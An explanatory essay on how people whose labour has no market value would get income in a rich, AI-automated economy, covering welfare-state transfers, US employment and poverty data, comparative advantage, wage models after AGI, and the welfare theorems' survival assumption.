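# The economic position of people with no labour to sell in a rich world

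## How income reaches people, and who already lives without wages

In rich countries most people live on wages, whether their own, those of a partner or parent, or those of strangers whom the state taxes. This arrangement needs enough people who can sell their work for more than it costs them to live. If many people could not, while their country stayed as rich or grew richer, it would raise the questions of what they would live on, how others would regard them and whether any government would still need their support. These questions belong to political economy, the study of how markets and power together determine who gets what. Some claim that political economy has no framework for this case. Others think that the welfare state has handled it for decades, since it already supports tens of millions of people who do not work. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has given the dispute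 practical importance.

### The four channels

Income can reach a person in four ways: through work, ownership, family and the state. A made-up household of four shows all of them. Rosa, the only one with a job, works in a bakery for $20 an hour, 2,000 hours a year, earning $40,000 before tax. Her husband Tom looks after their small daughter. Her father lives with them and draws a state pension of $18,000. The family's few shares pay $1,000 a year in dividends, and the state sends $2,000 for the child. The household's total income is $61,000 a year.

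Rosa's $40,000 is *labour income*, money for work. The dividends are *capital income*, money for owning things. The pension and the child payment are *transfers*, money received without giving anything in exchange. The money Rosa passes on to Tom and their daughter is also a transfer, though it appears in no government budget. Tom works all day without pay.

Rosa earns $20 an hour because, in a competitive market, the wage matches her *marginal product*, which is what output gains from one more hour of her work. In her case, an extra hour yields loaves worth $20 after the cost of flour and power. An owner who offered her $15 would lose her to a nearby bakery that could pay $18 and still profit, while an owner who had to pay $25 would cut her hours. Real employers often have enough bargaining power to pay less than the marginal product, but they have no reason to pay more. Her needs don't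 affect the wage. If a machine could make the same loaves for $4 an hour, no bakery would pay her more than $4, and she would make $8,000 for a full year's work unless she could earn more in another trade. The official American poverty line for a person living alone was about $16,330 in 2025. Tom and the daughter would also be poorer, because their income depends on her wage.

The *labour share* is the part of a country's total income that goes to people for their work. If the bakery earns $100,000 a year after paying its suppliers, and $60,000 of that goes to the staff, labour's share of its income is 60 per cent. The same calculation across every business and public employer in the country gives the national figure. Once the machine is in place, the bakery may earn more than before while labour's share drops towards nothing. The income that went to staff now goes to whoever owns the machine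 or, if bakeries compete hard, to customers as cheaper bread.

### Who has no job today

About half of all Americans have no job at any given time. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, says that 59.3 per cent of people aged 16 and over had a job in November 2026, and that 6.9 million people, or 4.0 per cent of the labour force, were unemployed. These figures imply that roughly 165 million adults had a job and 114 million did not. When nearly 60 million others are included, almost all of them children too young for the survey, people without a job slightly outnumber people with one.

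About 6 per cent of adults without a job, or 6.9 million people, are unemployed in the official sense, which covers only people who are looking for work. Pensioners are the largest group among the rest, which also includes students, people who look after children or relatives, and people who can't work because of illness or disability.

Few people without wages can live on what they own. A small percentage of people hold most of the wealth in capitalist economies, and a typical family's main asset is its home, which provides shelter but no cash. So family and the state have to support nearly everyone without a wage. The state's part is large and growing. Social Security, the American public pension, cost 4.19 per cent of national output in 2000 and 5.09 per cent in 2023, and the Center for Economic and Policy Research cites a projection of 5.95 per cent by 2040.

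How well this works depends partly on how poverty is measured. *Poverty in the United States* (Bijou and Shrider, 2026), an annual Census Bureau report, uses two measures. The official measure compares a family's cash income before tax, including pensions, with a fixed threshold. The supplemental measure also counts tax credits and benefits such as food assistance, and subtracts taxes, medical bills and the costs of working. In 2025 the official rate was 10.2 per cent (34.5 million people), the lowest since the series began in 1959, and the supplemental rate was 13.1 per cent.

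Both rates measure poverty after cash transfers. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, reports that Social Security lifted 28.7 million people over the poverty line in 2024, and that refundable tax credits, which go even to families who owe no tax, lifted 6.8 million. The Social Security figure equals about 8.5 per cent of the population. Supplemental poverty was 12.9 per cent that year, so without Social Security it would have been around 21 per cent if nobody had behaved differently. But without a public pension some old people would have worked longer, saved more or moved in with their children, so 21 per cent is probably too high.

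Social Security payments have greatly reduced poverty among older Americans, most of whom have left the labour market for good. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026), 28.5 per cent of Americans over 65 were poor in 1966, against 10.5 per cent of working-age adults. By 1974 the rate for the old had fallen to 14.6 per cent, mainly because Congress had expanded Social Security. In 2025 it was 9.8 per cent, close to the 9.2 per cent rate for working-age adults.

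A government can also stop sending people money. The US supplemental poverty rate fell from 11.8 per cent in 2019 to 7.8 per cent in 2021, then rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022, according to the Economic Policy Institute. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Supplemental Poverty Measure Reveals That Child Poverty Hit Record Low in 2021* (2026) attributes the low for children to a larger child tax credit and other pandemic relief, which Congress then allowed to lapse. The official poverty rate hardly moved in those years because it doesn't count tax credits.

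The economists Kearney and Sullivan (2025) credit public programmes with a marked fall in American poverty over four decades, but reject "the simplistic view that cash transfers alone can solve poverty". They want policy to strengthen skills and families as well. That may be right for people who are poor today, but the advice on skills depends on employers being willing to pay for them, which is in doubt for people whose labour has lost its market value.

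### The argument that the welfare state already covers the case

The American policy writer Matt Bruenig (2026) concludes from these facts that AI poses no new problem of distribution. His essay, *Labor-saving technologies and the welfare state*, first appeared in the online magazine The Argument in March 2026.

Capitalist economies distribute income by paying people for their labour and paying returns to owners of capital. Few people own much capital. Work is spread more widely, but people keep moving in and out of jobs, and at any given time many can't work at all. Any such economy therefore has a great many people who get little income from either source. The long-standing remedies are tax-funded unemployment benefits, along with child allowances, child care, education and health care that do not depend on having a job. Governments can also address concentrated wealth through targeted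 corporate taxes and social ownership, in which the public holds a stake in companies. If AI puts people out of work, they will join the many who already lose or leave jobs, since Americans move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year.

Bruenig also doubts the grimmest forecast about capital, in which a few AI companies absorb much of the national income. They could do that only by charging an enormous markup on the use of their models, and he points out that customers can easily switch. When he wrote, one marketplace listed 650 models, many of them free to run for anyone with a powerful enough computer. This is a decent argument against an AI monopoly, but it is less reassuring for Rosa. If AI companies can't keep the savings from replacing her, those savings go to bakery owners or to people who buy bread, and she gains from cheaper bread only if she has money to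 buy it.

Another essay in The Argument, *We may miss the sweatshops*, also supports Bruenig's case. Two worries have held welfare states back, that resources are scarce and that generous benefits discourage work. Automation should ease both. If someone's work adds $4 an hour to output, a benefit that leads them to stay at home reduces output by only $4 an hour, while machines produce the wealth that pays for the benefit.

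The public is less keen on direct income support than Bruenig. He opens with a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic research firm, in which 54 per cent of Americans wanted government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs and 17 per cent chose direct income support. He thinks this shows how poor the policy debate has become, but it could equally be evidence of how far voters would support his programme. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, also puts full employment ahead of cash payments and would spend gains from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

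### What would be new

In *Three More Thoughts on AI* (2026), Bruenig considers the possibility that AI and robots will make most human labour unnecessary. He writes that he has "no idea if this is true" and that he sees nothing like it now. If it did happen, the people living without wages would differ from those who do so today.

People left with no labour to sell would be able-bodied adults, but legislators built the present system mostly for people with an accepted reason not to work: children, the old, the disabled, and workers between jobs. AllSides' *Who the U.S. economic safety net leaves behind* summarises research from the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution. The research found that tax breaks and benefits lift many American children, parents and older people out of poverty, but do very little for working-age adults who aren't raising children.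 That group makes up half of all Americans in deep poverty, with incomes below half the poverty line, and it would grow if more people had no labour to sell. Bruenig could fairly answer that this is a fault of American law, and that universal programmes, which would pay people whatever their reason for not working, would fix it. Such programmes have been designed, but no country has yet had to run them for a large part of its healthy adults.

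They would also be out of work for good. Those 60 million yearly moves into joblessness are tolerable because a similar number of moves go the other way. Unemployment benefit insures people against a temporary loss of wages, and it stays affordable because they usually find work again. Someone who becomes permanently unemployable at 25 needs something more like a pension from that age.

There would also be fewer wage earners to tax. The United States now has about one person with a job for each person without. If a third of those in work lost it permanently, there would be two without for each one with. Payroll taxes pay for most of Social Security, so its funding would shrink as claims on the budget grew. Less income would reach people through their families, too. Tom depended on Rosa's pay, and if she lost her job, both would need support from the state. The state could still fund that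 support, because by assumption the country is as rich as before, and it could tax the owners of machines, land and companies instead of wages. Whether those owners would consent, when they no longer need the people the money is for, is a separate question. John Thomason, the editor who introduced the September version of Bruenig's essay, wrote that the tools are known, but "Whether or not we will do so is another matter entirely."

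### The labour market in late 2026

So far the American statistics show little of this. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, a level that the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. McCrory found no rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He did find weaker hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations. An AI company has an obvious interest in good news about jobs, although McCrory's finding fits poorly with the warnings of his own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written of a possible lasting underclass of unemployed or very-low-wage workers.

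Unemployment had dropped to 4.0 per cent by November, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, says it fell for the wrong reason. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year, while employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3 per cent over twelve months while prices rose 3.7 per cent. Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job have one. Others were alarmed. A labour force can shrink because people retire, because immigration falls, or because people give up looking for work. People who stop looking are not counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate is a poor measure of permanent exclusion from work. The share of adults with a job is a better measure, though it also falls as a population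 ages.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and its partner RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its 2005–2019 trend (about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million). White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. As Irwin and Brown note, the researchers allow that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The estimate also assumes that the pre-2020 trend would have continued. Even if it is right, 1.5 million is under 1 per cent of Americans in work, and the 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere suggest that employers still want workers,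 though not always those who expected office jobs.

The American figures therefore can't show whether existing theories would cope with permanent exclusion on a large scale. Each theory has to be tested directly against that case, and one that covers it must answer three questions. What does the market pay people whose work is worth little or nothing to any buyer? What are these people owed, and on what grounds, if they have not paid in and never will? What would make those who hold the wealth and power hand it over?

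## What it means to have no labour the market will pay for

People are *without saleable labour* if nobody would pay anything for the work they can do, or if that work is worth less than the legal minimum wage or less than *subsistence*, the least consumption on which a person can live. Those who also have no vote, military service or custom (money to spend in other people's shops) to offer are in a much worse position, because they have nothing at all that people with resources want.

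The legal minimum wage matters because it leaves people whose work is worth less than the minimum with no wage instead of a low one. The American federal minimum is $7.25 an hour. If a machine brings the value of Rosa's baking down to $4 an hour, and she can find nothing better, the law would leave her with no earnings instead of $8,000 a year. She couldn't live on her work in either case, but she would appear in the employment figures as a worker only if there were no minimum.

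Suppose a woman has a severe intellectual disability, and no employer would take her on even for nothing, because supervising her would cost more than she could produce. AI doesn't change this. She may have a vote, depending on where she lives, and her relatives may vote with her in mind. She also spends her disability benefit. If taxpayers give her $100 and she spends it on groceries in their shops, they get the $100 back but have fewer groceries. Each shopkeeper wants her money, but taxpayers as a group gain nothing from this, so her claim on them has to rest on something other than trade.

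A translator who earned $50,000 a year until her clients switched to AI may still have labour to sell. Her translations are now worth only what AI translation costs, perhaps a few cents a page, but she may be able to get other work. If a care home would hire her for $17 an hour, she can still earn a living, though her skill has lost most of its value. She has no saleable labour only when every job she could do pays less than she needs to survive. Even then she can vote, and she has savings to spend for a while.

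Losing the ability to sell work is a disaster only for people who own little else. An eighty-year-old man with $40,000 a year in dividends could earn almost nothing by working, but he is comfortable. Economists call what a person owns before any trade, including the ability to work, their *endowment*. His endowment consists of shares, which automation may well make more valuable.

Cart horses in 1920 could pull as well as earlier horses had, so their work still had value, but it was worth less than their keep. In his 2024 essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith explains that stables took up city land and caring for horses took up human time, and both had more profitable uses once motor vehicles arrived. Horses owned nothing and had no vote, so their owners alone decided whether to go on feeding them. Europe now has about a tenth of the horses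 it had in 1890.

### Why comparative advantage sets no floor under wages

Economists who doubt that AI could make people obsolete often appeal to *comparative advantage*. Whoever gives up least to make a thing has the comparative advantage in it, even if others make it faster. Smith's example, which he traces to the economist Paul Samuelson, is an investor who types faster than his secretary but employs him anyway, because each hour the investor spends typing is an hour not spent making deals.

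The same reasoning applies to machines. Suppose a machine can produce 100 reports in an hour, or 10 units of care, where a unit might be helping one old person to bathe. A human can produce one report or one unit of care in an hour. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each unit of care, while the human gives up only one. So the human should do the care. If a machine spends an hour on care while people spend ten hours writing reports, they produce 10 units of care and 10 reports. If they swap, they produce 10 units of care and 100 reports.

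That settles who should do what, but not what the human earns. Suppose machines are so plentiful that anyone can hire one for an hour at its running cost, which equals the price of 0.05 kg of grain. A unit of machine care then costs 0.005 kg, and a customer who doesn't mind which kind of care they get will pay a human no more than that. An adult living on grain needs roughly 0.65 kg a day, so at one unit of care an hour, she would have to work 130 hours a day to feed herself. She is still right to choose care, since writing reports would bring in a tenth as much. She has even gained from the machines in one respect, because an hour of care now trades for ten reports instead of the one it bought when only humans worked, but she still can't earn enough grain to live on.

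In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work that employers pay people for. He argues that a job can always exist for someone who will accept a low enough wage, but that comparative advantage does not prevent that wage from being too low to buy food.

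History seems to count against the idea that competition from machines could push wages below subsistence. Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, observes that population growth, cities and global communications have already put low-skilled workers in competition with enormous numbers of people who are better than them at every task, yet their incomes rose a great deal. But those competitors also had to eat. Barnett explains that in an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because workers starve, labour becomes scarcer and pay recovers. Where machines can do all the same work, the floor on wages is the cost of running a machine, which could be far less than the cost of keeping a person alive.

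### If machines are scarce

The human carer earns much more if machines are scarce. Suppose customers compete for every machine-hour and will pay 0.02 kg of grain for a report. A machine can now earn 2 kg an hour by writing reports, so nobody will use one for care unless the 10 units of care it provides in an hour also bring in 2 kg, or 0.2 kg each. The human can therefore charge up to 0.2 kg an hour and earn 2 kg in ten hours, enough to feed three people. She earns forty times as much as before, although she is no better at her job, because using a machine for care now means giving up the grain it could earn by writing reports.

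Smith argues that wages could stay high even if AI did everything better than people, because AI runs on computing power, or *compute*, and the supply of it is always finite. In his example, an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor $200, but the same compute would produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. Using it on the patient wastes $1,000, so the human doctor should see the patient. Smith answers the objection that compute will become very cheap by arguing that a richer society finds more valuable uses for it, so the cost of diverting it to lesser tasks keeps rising.

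The weak point is that scarce machines are very good investments, costing 0.05 kg an hour to run and earning 2 kg, so people will build more of them. As machines multiply, customers run out of reports that are worth 0.02 kg each to them, and the rent on a machine falls back towards its running cost. Smith needs either something that keeps machines scarce or new uses for them that appear as fast as the machines do.

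The record on new uses is mixed. In a June 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell said Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, could be read as a sign that people were running out of uses for computation so fast that its value halved every 18 months. Patel pointed out that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, now costs more than it did three years ago, even though much better chips exist, because smarter models have made an hour of its time more valuable. Smith's argument implies such a rise, but three years during a building boom are weak evidence of a permanent condition.

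On the supply side, Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. He also says that only a limit specific to AI protects wages. If the owners of machines can turn land and energy into more compute, they compete with people for both, and might bid up the price of food and fuel until many people can't afford them. In the clarified version of his essay, he therefore favours laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can use. High wages would then depend on legislators as well as on comparative advantage.

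### If buyers want a person

Customers might also refuse to use the machine. If a family will pay 0.3 kg of grain for an hour of care from a person and doesn't see a machine's care as a substitute, the machine's price of 0.005 kg no longer caps the carer's wage.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, bases his account of future work in *What will be scarce?* on the *relational sector*, his name for the part of the economy where a person's involvement is part of what the buyer pays for. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts, and estimates that these fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans. As automation makes other goods cheap, people have more left to spend, and the rich already spend disproportionately on these services. He cites research attributing over three quarters of past shifts between sectors, such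 as from farms to factories to services, to rising incomes.

He also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44 per cent in value when it was one of a kind instead of one of many, while an AI-made print gained only 21 per cent. Bidders seem to regard anything AI makes as easy to copy. The experiment measured a premium for owning something unique, so it is only indirect evidence on whether people would pay someone a living wage to help them bathe.

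People with only a mild taste for human work could in theory end up spending almost all their money on it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell imagines that machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1. If K and L are the quantities of each, total satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), and prices are proportional to the satisfaction that the last unit of each good adds. With one unit of human-made goods per head and five of machine-made goods, people spend 52 per cent of their money on the human-made ones. With ten units of machine-made goods, they spend 99 per cent, because another machine-made good would add almost no satisfaction.

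Trammell doubts that people will get their fill of goods and spend the rest of their money on human performers, because they keep inventing new things to want. He told Patel to imagine a Mongolian economist centuries ago, who might have predicted that his descendants would have all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. The arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 per cent of American output. Enjoying a human performance also takes time, and people give up more by spending that time as the alternatives improve. Most people would not go back to travelling by slow, bumpy horse even if the ride were free. Trammell expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero. He thinks wages may still rise, but that they could also vanish.

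Imas claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour's total share will hold up. He accepts that his case requires people to differ from horses. Customers cared about the delivery, not whether a horse had pulled it. Maxwell Tabarrok adds three differences in a follow-up to his essay. Engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a perfect substitute for people. People, unlike horses, can use new tools to become more productive. People also own the AIs and will spend the proceeds on goods and services that other people produce. He concedes that higher wages are not guaranteed. His point about ownership is true of the pensioner with shares but not of the translator, who owns none of the machines and benefits only if their owners buy something from her.

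### Models of wages after AGI

Economists use growth models to study which of these forces is stronger. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as tasks of differing complexity, which machines gradually take over. Early automation raises wages, because the economy grows richer and still needs people for everything the machines can't do, but later automation can lower them. If task complexity has a limit, machines eventually do every task and wages collapse. Wages keep rising if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do.

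Korinek and Suh took their dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. In the 20-year version, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts the start of the collapse in year three of the five-year version, which would be 2026 counting from Hinton's guess. Hourly pay in the United States lagged slightly behind prices in the year to November 2026, but that is far from a collapse. The model's mechanism is more useful than its dates. Wages can rise for years under automation and then drop suddenly, so rising pay today is weak evidence about pay near the end of the process. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise models the loss of tasks that need people against the speed at which AI makes people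 more productive in the remaining tasks.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models what happens to wages in the long run, after the transition. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that enough compute can do any human work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls work *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without it, as with producing food and energy, and *supplementary* if it can, as with crafts and hospitality. In his model, machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too, and some supplementary work may be left to humans.

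If computers can replicate a person's work, their wage can't exceed the cost of the compute needed to do it. If an hour of an accountant's work takes $6 of compute to replicate, no firm will pay her more than $6 for it, however rich the country is. People doing supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than that ceiling, since otherwise firms would automate it. Human skill is limited and compute keeps growing, so labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second today and cites an estimate that they might one day reach 10⁵⁴. All human brains together perform roughly 10²⁸, on the highest figure he uses.

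Yet total wages in his model never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative 1 per cent of workers lived apart and produced everything by the old methods, they would produce as much as they did before AGI. The AGI economy would lose whatever they had been adding to its output, which in a competitive market equals their wages. Competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise total output, so the workers' wages in the AGI economy must be at least as much as they would produce outside it.

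This argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce things. It fails in the grain example because the old methods need land, and the machine economy can outbid the settlers for it. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but thinks it is limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and land rents combined would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many workers own no land. The result also applies to total wages, so someone whose skill takes little compute to copy can lose nearly all of theirs while the total rises.

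Barnett thinks the scarcity of land and energy will eventually outweigh better technology and push wages down. He uses a standard formula, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, in which Y is output, A technology, L labour (including AGIs that work like people), K capital and W land, and the exponents add up to 1. Each worker's wage is proportional to Y/L. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1, and that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed. Output grows only about 500-fold, so the wage halves unless better technology makes up the difference. Technology has more than made up the difference since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett expects it could do so for many years after AGI. But he argues that innovation must eventually run into physical limits, and that each further AGI then lowers the wage.

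He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds are his own judgement, because the formula gives only the direction of the effect if land matters and technology stalls, not its timing. He also stresses that people could live well on dividends, state benefits or charity even if their wages were too low to live on.

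Restrepo is more optimistic about wages, but he ends his chapter by arguing that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". Workers may then still earn a decent wage, but threatening to stop work would give them no bargaining power.

### What the totals leave out

Average pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so if automation cuts the share by a tenth and raises output per worker by a fifth, the average wage rises by 8 per cent. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrial countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise pay. They attribute 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954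 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. Once the share drops below the wage-maximising level, further falls reduce pay. They also expect the falling share to cause serious social and political trouble even while wages rise.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University (not the Maxwell Tabarrok quoted above), applies the same arithmetic to the next ten years in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). Suppose that output per person would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, and that labour would get 60 per cent of output. If AI raises growth to 5 per cent, output after ten years is 34 per cent larger than it would have been. Labour's share can then fall to about 45 per cent without making workers as a whole worse off. At 10 per cent growth, output is more than twice as large as it would have been, and the share can fall to 28 per cent.

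In the most extreme case he considers, growth is 10 per cent a year and labour's share drops to 22.9 per cent. Workers as a whole would be no worse off than without AI if their share were 28.2 per cent, so they would need a transfer of 5.3 per cent of output. In his lowest growth forecast, output grows 2.1 per cent a year, labour's share is 56.6 per cent, and the transfer needed is 2.7 per cent of output. Ordinary growth with a large drop in labour's share would be the hardest combination to deal with, because there would be little extra output to share out.

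*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, reaches similar totals with a fuller model. In the model, AI takes over some of the work in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and displaced workers look for other jobs. The paper presents three scenarios that run to 2030 and assigns them no probabilities.

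| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

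In the extreme scenario the economy is a third larger, but labour's share of it falls to about three quarters of its old level, so labour's total income hardly changes. Almost the whole gain goes to the owners of capital. Pay per worker in cognitive occupations is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, and 17.9 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed, while wages in all other occupations are 33.6 per cent higher.

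Total wages can stay the same even if many people earn nothing. Suppose that without AI, ten workers would each earn $60,000 in an economy that produces $1 million. With AI, the economy produces $1,333,000 and labour's share is 45 per cent, so wages still add up to $600,000, while five workers earn $120,000 each and the other five earn nothing. By Alex Tabarrok's measure, no transfer is necessary, but replacing what the five have lost would take $300,000, or 22.5 per cent of output. The average wage would be even more misleading. It normally covers only people with jobs, so in this example it has doubled.

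Tabarrok acknowledges that a stable total doesn't protect every worker. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the cognitive occupations' pay to its no-AI level would take about 9 per cent of output, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. That figure combines the losses of people who kept their jobs at slightly lower pay with those of people who lost all their pay. Anthropic's public guide to the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, acknowledges reviewers' criticism that the model doesn't follow individual workers.

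Two assumptions also make the total look more favourable. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so electricians and nurses become scarce and their pay rises sharply, which offsets the losses in offices. Robots that could do their jobs would remove much of that offset. The model also lets the stock of machines and buildings grow fairly easily. When Korinek and colleagues make it much harder to add capital, the average wage in the extreme scenario falls from 9.7 per cent above its no-AI level to 9.2 per cent below it. With another combination of settings, in which AI is widespread but improves output only moderately and creates no new tasks for people, compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 per cent of the economy's gain.

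Tabarrok (2026) argues in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that the adjustment will be easier than it looks, because retiring accountants don't need to retrain and young people can train as nurses from the start. Governments could also compensate workers by cutting taxes on wages and taxing consumption instead, which would tax the spending of people who live on capital. Both remedies help people who have a wage or can expect one. A payroll tax cut does not help someone with no wage, and a consumption tax would raise the prices she pays, which is why Tabarrok adds that unemployed workers would still need payments.

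He gives two precedents for paying out on that scale. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of output in 2020, and after Britain abolished slavery, its government paid slave owners compensation worth roughly 5 per cent of output in a single settlement, none of which went to the people they had enslaved.

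## What free exchange guarantees, and whom it leaves out

Economists have a general case for free markets that starts from a single trade and does not depend on what any particular person earns. If a customer freely buys a loaf for $5, the baker would rather have the $5 and the customer would rather have the loaf, or one of them would have refused. Both have gained, at least by their own judgement.

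In his essay *Capitalism and Freedom* (1981), Milton Friedman bases his defence of capitalism on people's freedom to refuse a trade. He imagines several Robinson Crusoe households on separate islands, each producing everything it needs. When they make contact, they can specialise and trade, which raises total output. No household can lose, because one that dislikes the terms can go back to producing for itself. Friedman thinks the same holds in an economy with companies and money, where a worker can turn down a bad employer because there are others.

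Competition extends the argument from one trade to the whole economy. Suppose a loaf costs $2 to make and someone would pay $5 for it. A baker can sell it to them for $4, and both gain. People keep finding such trades until prices settle at a *competitive equilibrium*, where everyone buys the best they can afford, firms make as much profit as they can, and there is no shortage of anything.

By the *first welfare theorem*, a competitive equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no rearrangement of goods and work could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. To see why, suppose a planner found an arrangement that helped Rosa and hurt nobody. Rosa's new bundle must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because if it were cheaper they could have bought it and spent the change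 on something else they wanted. So the new bundles together cost more than everyone's income combined. But at market prices, total income equals the greatest value the economy can produce, so the economy cannot produce the planner's arrangement.

The *second welfare theorem* is roughly the converse of the first. Under some further conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. The redistribution has to be *lump-sum*, meaning that nobody can change what they pay or receive by behaving differently. Few real taxes meet this standard. People can reduce a tax on their wages, for example, by working less. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, calls the first theorem very strong because it needs so few assumptions, but also weak because markets cannot correct an unjust distribution of property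 and skills.

Real markets often fail to meet the conditions of both theorems. For instance, a factory's smoke may harm people who had no part in the sale, or buyers may misjudge what they are getting. Someone with nothing to sell has a problem that would remain even if every market worked perfectly.

The argument that free exchange is efficient doesn't require everyone to have something to trade. A voluntary trade benefits the people who make it, and someone with nothing to offer can't make one. Under perfect competition, people make every trade that would benefit both sides, but a baker gains nothing by selling a loaf to someone who can't pay. Vilks (2026) points out in *The Late and Tragic Triumph of an Economic Myth* that an outcome in which one person eats a whole pie while everyone else starves is still efficient if the eater is completely selfish, because giving up a slice would leave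 him worse off. The second welfare theorem shows that a society could feed everyone and keep its markets, but it gives property owners no reason to agree to the redistribution this would require.

Economists have long known this. Léon Walras, who founded the mathematical theory of equilibrium, wrote in 1874 that his demonstration of free competition "leaves the question of justice completely aside". Vilks complains that students and politicians miss the caveat, partly because economists spent decades calling these outcomes "Pareto optimal", which sounds like "best". Almost half of the relevant literature still used that phrase in 2011, forty years after a leading textbook suggested "efficient" instead.

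### The survival assumption

Standard theory assumes that such people do not exist. *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) gives conditions under which some set of prices will balance supply and demand in every market at once. It excludes, by definition, any bundle of goods too small to keep a person alive, and assumes that everyone starts with enough to live on and a little of every good to spare. Everyone could therefore survive without trading, a premise known as the *survival assumption*. Since people can always refuse to trade, nobody can starve in equilibrium.

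Friedman's island example also assumes that a household has somewhere to produce for itself if it stops trading. A baker without land or an oven lacks that protection, though philosophers disagree about whether life without trade is the right comparison. *Milton Friedman on Freedom and the Negative Income Tax* argues that people who accept Friedman's case for markets should give absolute priority to his negative income tax, which would pay money to people on low incomes through the tax system.

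Arrow and Debreu call their assumption "clearly unrealistic", but they needed something like it because the equations may have no solution if someone owns nothing of value and so has no income. They also proved a version with a milder condition, that everyone can do at least one kind of work that helps to produce something people want. Most adults today meet that condition, but people whose labour has become worthless do not.

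Hammond (1991), in *Irreducibility, Resource Relatedness and Survival in Equilibrium with Individual Non-convexities*, explains why the stronger assumption, that everyone can supply every good, is absurd. Building work in Peru and building work in Norway are different goods, so everyone would have to be able to supply both at the same time. Arrow told Hammond that he and Debreu had at first overlooked the need for any such assumption, and later delayed their paper while they looked for a better one.

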